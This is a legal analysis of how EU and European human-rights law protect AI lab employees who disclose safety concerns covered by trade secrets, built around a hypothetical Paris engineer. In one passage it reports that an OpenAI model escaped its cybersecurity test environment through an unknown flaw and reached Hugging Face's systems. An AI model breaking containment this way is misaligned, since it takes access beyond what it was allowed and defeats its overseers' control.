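# Legal Protection in Europe for AI Lab Employees Who Disclose Safety Concerns Covered by Trade Secrets

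## What AI lab staff know and which European laws apply

An AI company employee who tells an outsider about a safety problem will often disclose a trade secret, which is roughly information that has commercial value because the company keeps it secret. Europe has no single statute for this situation, so protection comes from three bodies of law that were not designed together. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive, lets companies sue over leaked secrets and lists the cases in which a court must dismiss the suit. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, forbids employers to punish people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that predates the EU and covers more countries, protects freedom of expression, including that of employees.

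AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most labs have their headquarters in the United States but also employ people in Europe.

### What insiders hold

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests.

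Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen or to break into a computer network. The results depend heavily on which version of the model the testers use. The public version refuses many requests and has filters, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that company staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A person who has seen the helpful-only scores may therefore know things that testing the public product would not reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the released product can hide the underlying model's full capabilities from testers.

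Labs also keep records of incidents. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an incident that became public. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Security weaknesses are awkward to disclose because people could use a full public account of one to exploit it. They include flaws in the lab's own defences that could let someone steal a model's weights, and ways to get a dangerous request past a model's filters.

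Finally, staff know about decisions to skip or shorten tests, which may be recorded only in emails, meeting notes and release schedules. The news that a lab had cut a test from three weeks to four days might be quite useful to a regulator, but it would be of very little use to a competitor.

### Why outsiders seldom see it

When an AI model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model that a company uses only in house gets no such outside scrutiny, and Kwon and Casper argue that regulators therefore cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Under the AI Act, the EU's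 general law on artificial intelligence, and its accompanying code of practice, a company must provide a detailed report when it puts a general-purpose model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper read the rules as requiring mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

Labs invite outside evaluators to test their models, but the labs set the terms. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators could often query a model and read its answers but not examine its internals. They also found that evaluators received limited and often unverifiable information about the model and had only days to finish. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

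Access has since deepened in places. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It also explained that Anthropic does not simply publish everything because some of the information could be "useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could state its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason and possibly also a safety reason, and readers of the published version cannot separate the two.

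*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats disclosure by employees as exceptional and gives the example of a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter. They complained, in a passage quoted by Sayidali and colleagues, that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

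### What an employee needs protection from

An employee who discloses a concern anyway faces three separate risks, and a rule that removes one can leave the others unchanged.

The company can sue over the disclosure of a trade secret. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, disclosure without the company's consent is unlawful if it breaches a confidentiality agreement or any other duty of secrecy, unless one of the directive's exceptions applies. The directive calls for fast interim orders before a full trial, because a secret cannot be made secret again once it is published. Damages can take account of the company's lost earnings and "moral prejudice". A country may limit the damages employees owe if they acted without intent, but this is little help to whistleblowers, who normally act on purpose. An outside expert or journalist who receives the material can also be liable if they knew or should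 have known that the source was disclosing it unlawfully. These are all civil claims, and whether the state can also prosecute the employee depends on each country's criminal law.

An employer can also retaliate without going to court, most obviously by dismissal. The Whistleblower Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including bad references, non-renewal of temporary contracts, industry blacklists and psychiatric referrals. Retaliation is usually hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. The company said the objections had nothing to do with the firing, which the executive disputes. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation. An employer can also give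 a breach of secrecy as its reason, as OpenAI did when it parted ways with three researchers in the autumn of 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The remaining risk lies in what the employee has signed. A contract can cover much more than trade secrets. It can forbid criticism of the company for life and make money conditional on that promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues think the law would have done little for him. Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026), which announces a collection of 22 cases, 16 of them anonymous, also states that the right path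 for an insider depends partly on what that person signed.

A contract claim and a trade-secret claim are legally distinct, even though the same confidentiality clause can support both. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves contract law as it stands, so a court that rejects the trade-secret claim has not necessarily decided whether the employee is liable for breach of contract.

### Directives, regulations and the Convention

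A directive is an EU law that sets a goal and a deadline for the member states, each of which then passes its own statute. A regulation applies as written in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, so an engineer in Paris can look up the company's safety duties in the Act itself, but needs the French whistleblowing statute for protection against dismissal. An employee generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company and must rely on national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows.

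An employee's protection therefore depends on the country. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put the Whistleblower Directive into national law, and many were late. Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans record in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* that the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against Germany, Luxembourg, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Estonia in March 2025. By July 2025 every member state had a law, though not necessarily an adequate one. In their guide for would-be AI whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found fault with several of the laws, both in the subjects they covered and in their measures against retaliation.

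National laws would differ even if every state complied fully with both directives, because each directive sets only a minimum. A state may protect trade secrets more strongly than the Trade Secrets Directive requires, provided that it keeps the directive's exceptions. It may also give whistleblowers more protection than the Whistleblower Directive requires.

The Convention is a treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body. Its members include all 27 EU states, Britain and Switzerland. The Convention binds states, not companies, but it affects a dispute between a lab and its engineer because the national court deciding the case must respect Article 10. An engineer who loses at every national level can bring a complaint against the country, not the lab, before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

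### How the three laws divide the work

| | Lawsuit or prosecution over the secret | Dismissal or other retaliation | Enforcement of a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Directive | Court must dismiss the company's civil claim if an exception applies | No rule | Leaves contract law as it stands |
| Whistleblower Directive | No liability for a report or public disclosure that meets its conditions | Prohibited | No agreement can waive or limit the employee's rights |
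| Article 10 | Any penalty or damages must be proportionate | Court must weigh the dismissal against freedom of expression | Court must weigh enforcement against freedom of expression |

The Trade Secrets Directive offers the narrowest protection, because it only gives a defence to someone the company has already sued. Its exceptions include disclosures that exercise freedom of expression or reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest. An engineer could win in court on one of these exceptions and still lose their job.

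The Whistleblower Directive gives the people it covers much stronger protection than the other two laws. Once an employee shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused the detriment unless the employer proves otherwise. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions also counts as a lawful disclosure of the secret under the Trade Secrets Directive. The information must concern a breach of one of the EU laws on the directive's list, which has included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The employee must also report internally to the employer, report externally to a competent authority or, in limited circumstances, disclose the information publicly. The directive does not cover a danger that involves no breach, however grave. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that ordinary whistleblower laws were no use to them because the risks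 they feared were not yet illegal.

Article 10 does not limit protection to disclosures about a list of laws. The Strasbourg court weighs the disclosure as a whole, using six questions it set out in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). In that case, the prosecutor general's office had dismissed a press officer for passing on two letters that showed political pressure on prosecutors, and he won. One question is how much the disclosure harmed the employer. Abazi and colleagues note that the Whistleblower Directive has no equivalent balancing of that harm. Article 10 can therefore cover cases that the directive does not, but the outcome is harder for an engineer to predict.

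### An example

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works in the Paris office of a lab that has just released a general-purpose model. Before the release, the lab tested whether the model could help a person with modest training produce a dangerous virus. Under its written policy, the lab will not release a model that scores above a set threshold without extra safeguards. While looking for something else, the engineer finds the results. The model scored above the threshold, but the lab released it on schedule with no extra safeguards. The public summary mentions biological testing but gives no score. The engineer's contract forbids disclosing any internal information.

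Is the score a trade secret if its commercial value may come mainly from hiding how bad it is? Did the lab break the AI Act or only its own policy, and what if the engineer honestly gets this wrong? Must the engineer go to a manager first, or is it safe to go straight to a regulator? Does the law protect showing the score to a university biologist who could confirm what it means, and would it treat a newspaper differently? Does it protect handing over the full test record as proof, or even a copy of the model so that others can repeat the test? A colleague who found the same file in the London, Zurich or San Francisco office might get different answers to all of these questions.

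## When safety information is a trade secret

Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, the lab in the Paris example can sue over a leaked test score only if the score is a trade secret. Article 2(1) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

### Applying the three conditions

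Information counts as secret as long as the people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, so it can stay secret even when several hundred employees know it. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) points out that a combination can be secret even if every element of it is public. That could matter for training methods, which may consist largely of published techniques combined in an unpublished way.

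Commercial value can be actual or potential. Information has commercial value, for example, if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the company's technical potential, business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. This example comes from Recital 14, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the directive's articles.

To show that it took reasonable steps, a company has to prove what it did to protect the information, according to Hiéramente's (2018) *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger*, an expert opinion for the German parliament. It cannot just declare afterwards that it wanted secrecy. The German government set a fairly low standard in the notes to its draft law. A company need not mark every document, and general rules in internal policies or employment contracts can be enough. According to Dubey, national courts differ in how strictly they apply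 this condition.

Here is roughly how the conditions apply to five kinds of lab information, though a court would look at the particular document.

| Information | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps? | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless the lab has released them | Yes: a rival could run the model without paying to train it | Likely, if few staff can copy them | Almost certainly |
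| Training methods | Often, including new mixtures of known techniques | Yes, if they would save a rival time or money | Depends on who has access and on what terms | Usually |
| Unpublished evaluation results | Yes, unless outsiders can easily get the same results | Usually: they show rivals what the model can do and where it is weak | Access limits and a confidentiality clause may be enough | Probably |
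| Incident log | Yes, except for incidents already public | Varies: some entries would help a rival or an attacker, others would only embarrass the lab | As for evaluation results | Depends on the entry |
| Bare fact that the lab skipped a safety test | Yes, if only insiders know | Doubtful: a rival could do little with it | Doubtful if staff discuss release schedules freely | Disputed |

Evaluation results are a harder case than weights because outsiders can sometimes produce their own. Under the directive, independent discovery is lawful, and so is testing a product that is on the market, unless a valid legal duty, such as a contract term, forbids it. A university biologist who tested the public model and got the same score could therefore normally publish it. The lab's score is still not "readily accessible", because a serious biological test takes specialists and time, and outsiders generally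 cannot run it on the helpful-only version.

The skipped test is even harder to classify as a trade secret or not, because it contains no technique or data. Any commercial value it has lies in what the lab would lose if customers and regulators found out, and lawyers disagree about whether that counts as commercial value.

### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a trade secret?

German lawyers were arguing about "illegal secrets" by the 1930s. *Der neue Straftatbestand des § 23 GeschGehG und das Whistleblowing* (Reinbacher, 2019) describes two solutions from before the directive. Some lawyers held that information about a company's unlawful practices was not a trade secret, so a whistleblower could disclose it freely. Others held that it was a trade secret and asked whether the disclosure was justified. The choice still matters under the directive. If the information is not a trade secret, the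 employee needs no defence to a trade-secret claim and their motive is irrelevant. If it is, the disclosure has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 5.

Hiéramente argues that evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret. The directive requires only that information be valuable because it is secret, and in its notes, the German government measured that value by the harm disclosure would do, without requiring a market price. News of a skipped safety test could damage a lab's reputation and reduce its sales, so on this reading the secret has value. Hiéramente adds that the exception for revealing wrongdoing would be pointless if such information were never a trade secret. There are also practical reasons to treat it as one, since incriminating material usually sits in the same files as ordinary business information, and the definition has to work against thieving competitors as well as whistleblowers.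 A company may also want to keep evidence confidential while it investigates and prepares to approach the authorities. This last reason would sometimes apply to an AI lab, such as one that has found a serious flaw and needs two weeks to fix it.

Brockhaus (2020), in *Das Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz*, argues instead against protecting evidence of lawbreaking as a trade secret. His main argument is that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding a violation. The state can stop violations only if the authorities learn of them, so it would be contradictory for the law also to protect the violator's wish to keep them quiet. Lawyers must keep their clients' crimes secret, but Brockhaus explains this by the special need for trust between lawyer and client, which has no equivalent between a company and its staff. Another argument is that evidence of lawbreaking has no commercial value the law should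 recognise, because otherwise a company could claim the cost of its own exposure as damages. Brockhaus puts little weight on this and accepts that exposure can hurt a company financially.

He also answers the objection that the exception for wrongdoing would become pointless. Someone who reports that a carmaker has fitted illegal devices to cheat emissions tests will probably have to reveal some lawful engine designs to prove it, and would still need the exception for those designs. An AI employee could be in the same position if the only way to prove that a published safety claim was false was to hand over the lab's test questions.

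Article 2(1) does not require a company to have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Recital 14 seems at first to support Brockhaus, because it describes trade secrets as information that a company has "a legitimate interest in keeping" confidential, but a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot add a requirement to it. Before the directive passed, Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament that opposed it, objected in *Trade Secrets* (2016) that the definition did not exclude information about illegal or harmful activities. It gave the example of German vehicle inspectors who could not check engine software for emissions cheating because carmakers claimed trade secrets. It also predicted that Germany would lose its existing rule that a company must show a legitimate interest in secrecy.

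Germany's new Trade Secrets Act took effect in April 2019. Section 2, in the justice ministry's official text, adds a legitimate interest in secrecy to the directive's three conditions. The government's draft did not include this requirement, but parliament added it after several experts asked for it. Hiéramente was among those who suggested it, although he believed that a company could have a legitimate interest in keeping wrongdoing secret, so the addition does not settle whether wrongdoing can be a trade secret.

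The condition that German law adds to the directive's definition may not be valid. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, says the directive follows the definition in TRIPS, the world trade agreement, which has no such condition either. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, the practical relevance of the German addition is doubtful because a member state may extend the directive's protection but not restrict it. Brockhaus quotes another German scholar, Ohly, who considers the addition either superfluous or contrary to the directive. Brockhaus replies that member states have some freedom in how they put a directive into national law, and that the directive nowhere says that illegal secrets deserve protection.

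Hiéramente's reading fits the directive's text better. Recital 14 gives financial interests as one example of what disclosure can harm, and a scandal harms them. An employee outside Germany should assume that evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret, and relying on the opposite view would be risky even in Germany.

The German rule would not help with many AI safety concerns anyway, because Brockhaus's argument covers only unlawful conduct. He defines a legitimate interest as one that the law recognises or at least tolerates. The lab in the Paris example broke its own policy, but if it broke no law, its interest in hiding the score would probably be legitimate even under his definition. The same is true of a lab's interest in hiding a dangerous capability that it has no legal duty to reveal.

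### What falls outside the definition

The definition of a trade secret excludes trivial information and the skills and experience that employees gain in the normal course of their work. An engineer who has spent two years designing biological tests can use that skill at another lab, or explain to a journalist how such tests generally work. This exclusion does not cover the lab's own question set or its model's score. The line between skill and secret is not sharp, and Greens/EFA complained that negotiators had dropped an amendment under which knowledge gained on the job could never be a trade secret.

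Published information is not a trade secret either. Labs often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Nothing in the card is secret any longer, but information left out of it can be, like the score in the Paris example.

*Trade Secrets and the Right to Information* (Sandeen and Mylly, 2020) explains that no trade-secret claim can succeed over information that was already public at the time of the alleged misuse. This applies even if someone other than the lab published it. An employee who repeats what a newspaper has printed is therefore fairly safe from such a claim. Confirming an anonymous leak is riskier, because the confirmation may itself be new information.

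Sandeen and Mylly stress that trade-secret law does not protect all confidential information. Anyone may share information it does not protect, unless another law or legal principle restricts it. An employee's contract usually does, and the Paris engineer's contract would cover even the fact that a test was skipped.

An employee who has signed no confidentiality agreement may still owe the employer a duty of loyalty that includes discretion. In Germany this duty comes from section 241(2) of the Civil Code, and the Trade Secrets Act does not change duties under the employment relationship. Brockhaus describes a growing view that an employee does not breach the duty by reporting legal violations to the competent authority. This view builds on a 2001 decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court found a dismissal unlawful because it violated the employee's right to make a criminal complaint.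 The view would not obviously cover disclosures to a newspaper, or reports of a danger that involves no legal violation.

Journalists and outside experts usually have no contract with the lab, so its case against them can depend entirely on whether the information is a trade secret. If it is not, the directive gives the lab no claim against them.

### Why lawful access is not enough

Article 4 deals separately with acquiring a secret and disclosing it. Acquiring a secret without the company's consent is unlawful if the person accesses, takes or copies, without authorisation, files that contain the secret or from which it could be deduced. It is also unlawful if it involves any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

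An employee who reads a file that their job gives them access to has normally acquired the secret lawfully. Brockhaus reports that the German government took this view in the notes to its draft, but did not extend it to employees who breach their duties to get the information. The Paris engineer is probably safe on this point if the results folder was open to them, but probably not if they used a colleague's password. Permission to read the results may not include permission to copy them, so downloading them to a personal laptop could be unlawful even if reading them on a work computer was not.

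Disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if the person acquired it unlawfully, or is breaching a duty to keep it secret or to limit its use. An engineer who had permission to read a file can therefore still disclose it unlawfully, because they promised confidentiality in return for access.

A whistleblower's motive matters only when the court considers the exceptions to the prohibition on disclosure. The old German offence of betraying trade secrets applied only to people who acted to compete, to benefit themselves or someone else, or to harm the company. German criminal liability still requires a motive from a similar list, but the civil prohibition does not. Hiéramente concludes that the civil prohibition now clearly covers even a whistleblower who acts purely in the public interest.

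### Whether a report to a regulator ends secrecy

An employee needs a legal basis for disclosing documents to a regulator, but the disclosure does not normally end the documents' secrecy. Sandeen and Mylly distinguish between sharing information and making it known in a way that destroys its secrecy. A regulator's staff are a limited group, and the directive does not release authorities from any confidentiality duties they have. If the engineer sent the score to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the score would most likely still be a trade secret. A colleague who later gave the same score to a newspaper could face a claim for disclosing it. The engineer's report would not show that the lab had failed to protect the score, since the law requires only reasonable steps.

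The information can still lose its secrecy if the authority publishes it. The directive does not override rules that allow or require authorities to release business information they hold, including the EU's regulation on public access to documents. It also does not override rules that require companies to give trade secrets to an authority in the public interest, so a lab cannot use the directive to withhold information that another law requires it to give a regulator.

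## Defences to a trade-secret claim under EU law

Suppose the lab in the Paris example sues, and proves that the test score was a trade secret and that the engineer broke a duty of confidence by disclosing it. The engineer can still win. Under Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss the claim if the engineer disclosed the score for any of these purposes:

- to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information
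- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that the engineer acted to protect the general public interest
- to inform workers' representatives who needed the information for their legitimate work
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises

These exceptions, apart from the one for workers' representatives, apply to acquiring a secret as well as disclosing it, so they can help an engineer who copied a file without permission. Article 3(2) separately makes any disclosure lawful if other EU or national law allows it, so whistleblower statutes can defeat a trade-secret claim.

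### How Article 5 got its wording

The European Commission's 2013 draft had a narrower exception for wrongdoing. As quoted in *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Protection in the European Union* (Abazi, 2016), it required the person to reveal "an applicant's misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", where the applicant is the company that sues. The disclosure had to be necessary for this, and the person had to act in the public interest. After pressure from the European Parliament, negotiators agreed in December 2015 on a text without the necessity test. They also removed the reference to the applicant, so an engineer can apparently rely on the exception to expose misconduct by one of the lab's customers or partners.

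Dubey notes that stricter national laws must leave these exceptions intact. A Council of the European Union paper (2014) shows that governments accepted this limit particularly to protect the rights of defendants.

Parliament approved the directive in April 2016, with 503 votes in favour, a few days after newspapers began to publish the Panama Papers. The public-health campaign group EPHA predicted in *European Parliament's vote turns health into a trade secret* (2016) that the law would gag whistleblowers and keep data on the safety of medicines from regulators. The second prediction was overstated, because the directive does not affect rules that require companies to give information to authorities.

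Abazi made more specific criticisms, several of which still matter, about the scope of "misconduct", the meaning of "general public interest" and the burden of proof. In May 2016 the Greens in the European Parliament launched a draft whistleblower directive that, as Abazi describes it, would have made the company prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that a disclosure was dishonest or not in the public interest. The EU adopted a Whistleblower Directive in 2019. Dubey sees it and the Trade Secrets Directive as reinforcing each other, which is a fair reply for disclosures about breaches of the EU laws that the Whistleblower Directive covers. For other disclosures, a whistleblower who is sued still depends on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive and national law.

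### Revealing wrongdoing

An engineer who relies on this exception has to show that the disclosure revealed wrongdoing. Recital 20, which deals with whistleblowing, refers to "directly relevant" wrongdoing, so the exception would not protect the release of unrelated secrets from the same folder. The Paris engineer would have a stronger defence for publishing only the score and the lab's threshold than for publishing the test questions as well, unless nobody could understand the score without them.

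Abazi points out that the exception seems not to cover wrongdoing that a whistleblower only expects. The harm that worries AI lab staff has usually not happened yet, but the exception requires only that the misconduct be past or present. If releasing the model without safeguards was misconduct, the engineer can reveal it before anyone misuses the model. It is harder to justify a disclosure a month before the release, when managers could still change their minds. The engineer would then have to argue that something already done, such as an instruction to leave the score out of a safety report, was itself misconduct.

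The engineer must also have acted to protect the general public interest. A judge would have to infer that purpose from the engineer's behaviour, such as whom they told, how much they disclosed and whether they asked for money. Dubey reads the condition as excluding disclosures for personal gain or out of malice. However, Article 5 does not require the public interest to be the only motive, so an employee with a genuine safety concern could still meet the condition even if they were also angry about a missed promotion. The condition may be harder for AI researchers to meet because they often move between competing labs. If one of them reveals a former employer's bad test results a month after joining a rival, the former employer will argue that the purpose was commercial.

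It is unclear what the word "general" adds. Abazi asks whether the defence would cover a case like *Browne v Associated Newspapers*, a British dispute over newspaper allegations that a chief executive had used company resources for private purposes. A risk that a model could help someone start an epidemic would surely qualify, but a lab's exaggeration of how well its model writes advertising copy might not.

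Abazi's most serious objection is that the whistleblower has to prove both the wrongdoing and the public-interest purpose. The directive does not expressly allocate the burden of proof for the exceptions, but courts generally put it on the party that relies on an exception, so Abazi is probably right about the practical effect. By trial, the engineer will probably have lost access to the lab's systems, where most of the evidence is. They may have to ask the court to order the lab to produce the test records, and courts' powers to do this vary by country.

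An engineer can also be honestly wrong, for example if the lab added a filter just before the release and told only the deployment team. In that case there was no misconduct to reveal, and Article 5 has no rule on honest mistakes. Recital 20 leaves room for a court to excuse someone who "had every reason to believe in good faith" that they met the criteria. But the court does not have to excuse the mistake, and "every reason" is a stricter standard than the "reasonable grounds" that the Whistleblower Directive requires. An engineer might not meet that standard if they could have checked with the deployment team but did not.

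In Recital 20 of the directive, good faith is only a possible excuse for whistleblowers who are wrong. The European Parliament's summary combines the recital's two halves, which makes good faith look like an extra condition even for whistleblowers who are right.

### A dangerous capability and no broken rule

Article 5 is hardest to apply when a lab finds a dangerous capability in its model but has broken no law. The wrongdoing exception can apply only if "misconduct" or "wrongdoing" includes lawful conduct.

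There is a good textual argument that "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" include lawful conduct. The directive lists "illegal activity" separately, so the other two words would be redundant if they also meant only illegal acts. Other language versions of the directive, which have equal legal force, support this reading. The French text has *un acte répréhensible*, a reprehensible act, and the German text has *berufliches oder sonstiges Fehlverhalten*, professional or other misconduct. In the notes to its implementing bill, the German government accepted that unethical but lawful conduct could count, giving the example of child labour in a country that permits it.

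Abazi reads the text more narrowly, although she favours more protection for whistleblowers. To her, the exception seems to exclude legal conduct that deserves public attention, such as setting up the offshore companies in the Panama Papers. A lab's lawyers could add that courts tend to interpret exceptions strictly, and that "misconduct" should mean something about as serious as the "illegal activity" next to it. They would also object that a company cannot plan around a standard that depends on a judge's ethical views.

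The broader reading is more convincing, mainly because the narrow one makes two of the three terms redundant. But even the broader reading requires somebody to have behaved badly, so it does not cover an employee who reveals only that a model has a dangerous capability. If a lab discovers that its model can help novices make a pathogen, restricts access to the model and starts work on safeguards, an employee who leaks the result has not revealed any misconduct.

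The Paris engineer has a better case, because the lab released the model in breach of its own written policy. If the lab had published that policy, it also misled people who relied on it. Publishing a summary that mentions biological testing but omits an alarming result could be misconduct too, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

A lab that never had a policy would be harder to accuse of misconduct. The engineer would need some other standard to judge the release by, and the most obvious one is what comparable labs do. If most of them add safeguards at that level of capability, releasing without any looks reckless. If the labs disagree about what the score means, a court would probably see the dispute as a difference of professional opinion.

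### Freedom of expression

The exception for freedom of expression does not require wrongdoing, so it is the most promising defence for an employee who reveals only a danger. It refers to the right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has at least the scope it has under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A national court should therefore take account of the Guja criteria, which the European Court of Human Rights uses to decide whether to protect a whistleblower.

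The text of Article 5 does not limit this exception to journalists. It protects the right to freedom of expression and information, which the Charter gives to everyone, and mentions respect for the media only as part of that right. A lab might still object that the exception is meant for journalists, because Recital 19 singles out investigative journalism and the protection of sources.

Employees can rely on the exception for free expression even if they do not meet the conditions of the exception for wrongdoing. A more serious objection to this is that whistleblowers should have to use the exception written for them, because its conditions have no effect if those who cannot prove misconduct or a public-interest purpose can rely on free expression instead. But the Charter ranks above any directive, and Article 1(2) provides that the Trade Secrets Directive does not affect the exercise of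 the Charter right to free expression. Parliament and the governments could not have removed that right by adding a second, more detailed exception.

Almost any leak is a form of expression, so the directive would protect hardly any secrets if the exception covered every disclosure. A court therefore has to weigh the value of the disclosure against the harm to the company. Dubey notes that the directive gives no precise test for this and leaves the balancing to national courts. An engineer who told one biosecurity agency about the score would have a much stronger case than one who posted the full test record online.

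### Legitimate interests

The exception for legitimate interests requires an interest that EU or national law recognises, but it does not require wrongdoing or a public-interest purpose. Protecting life and health should qualify, since the Charter protects both. An engineer could also argue that the law recognises this interest even when a lab has complied with every specific duty, because one of the AI Act's stated aims is a high level of protection of health and safety.

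This argument would again justify too many disclosures. Nearly every company has secrets with some bearing on health or safety, and a court is unlikely to let any employee publish them all. It would probably require a specific, serious danger and a disclosure that could help avert it. Telling an authority that can order a recall meets these requirements better than telling a newspaper.

The French courts have applied the exception in a more ordinary dispute. Speed Rabbit Pizza had used an internal document from its competitor Domino's as evidence in a lawsuit between them, and Domino's sued for breach of a trade secret. In June 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that the right to prove one's case can justify producing a trade secret in court if the document is indispensable as evidence and the intrusion is strictly proportionate. It overturned the judgment against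 Speed Rabbit because the lower court had not checked whether these conditions were met. An engineer who challenges a dismissal could use the same argument to put the test score before the judge, but it would not justify giving the score to anyone outside the case.

### Disclosure to workers' representatives

Employees may disclose a trade secret to their representatives if the representatives need it to carry out their functions. Those functions depend on national law and often consist mainly of pay, working conditions and safety at work, so a model that endangers the public but not the staff may seem to fall outside them.

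In France it can be, because under the Labour Code a member of the staff committee who learns, for instance from a worker, of a grave risk to public health or the environment must alert the employer immediately. The Paris engineer could therefore plausibly show the score to a committee member, who would have a legal reason to need it. The exception protects only that disclosure, so the committee member would need another legal basis to pass the score to anyone outside the company. This route may help an engineer whose manager has ignored the problem, if the French office is large enough to have a committee.

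### National versions

National legislators have changed the wording of the wrongdoing exception, in particular the part about motive.

| Law | Conduct revealed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5(b) | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Person acted to protect the general public interest |
| Germany, Trade Secrets Act, section 5 | Unlawful act, or professional or other misconduct | Disclosure is suited to protecting the general public interest |
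| France, Commercial Code, Article L.151-8 | Illegal activity, fault or reprehensible conduct | Person acted in good faith to protect the general interest |
| Ireland, from 2018 until the repeal of the motive requirement | Wrongdoing listed in the whistleblower statute | Person acted to protect the general public interest, if the disclosure involved a trade secret |

The German government's bill required whistleblowers to intend to protect the public interest. Parliament instead required that the disclosure be suited to protecting it, so a court can consider the likely effect and disregard the whistleblower's motives. A company could argue that this widens the exception so far that trade-secret protection falls below the directive's minimum. A German court that accepted the argument might read the intention requirement back into the statute.

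Section 5 may also protect an employee where nobody has done anything wrong. It starts with a general exception for legitimate interests and lists free expression, exposing wrongdoing and disclosure to workers' representatives only as examples. It also omits the directive's condition that EU or national law must recognise the interest. This gives a German employee who discloses a danger that breaks no law more room for argument than the directive does.

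France kept the purpose requirement and added one of good faith. The addition is questionable, because member states may not narrow the exceptions. It probably makes little practical difference, though, since a person who acts to protect the public will seldom act in bad faith. The French text also expressly includes disclosures under the country's whistleblower statute.

Irish law matters here because several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 originally made a whistleblower's motive irrelevant. In 2018 the regulations that implemented the Trade Secrets Directive required whistleblowers who disclosed trade secrets to have acted to protect the general public interest. This left Irish whistleblowers worse off, although the Directive was meant to harmonise protection for companies. The Protected Disclosures (Amendment)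 Act 2022, which implemented the Whistleblower Directive, removed that requirement.

Irish law is also unusually helpful to workers who disclose dangers that break no law. The wrongdoing listed in the 2014 Act includes a likely danger to any individual's health or safety, and a person who makes a protected disclosure is immune from most civil claims. However, safety testers could fall outside the Act, because it excludes matters that the worker or employer is responsible for detecting, unless the employer has done something wrong or failed to act. A tester who finds a dangerous capability would therefore do better to complain about how the lab responded to the finding than about the finding itself.

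### How often defendants use the exceptions

Courts have had few opportunities to settle these questions. *Trade Secrets Litigation Trends in the EU* (2023), a study for the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), examined 695 proceedings between January 2017 and October 2022. Defendants raised the Article 5 exceptions "very rarely". The study gives no exact number, and it is incomplete because many countries do not publish lower-court judgments.

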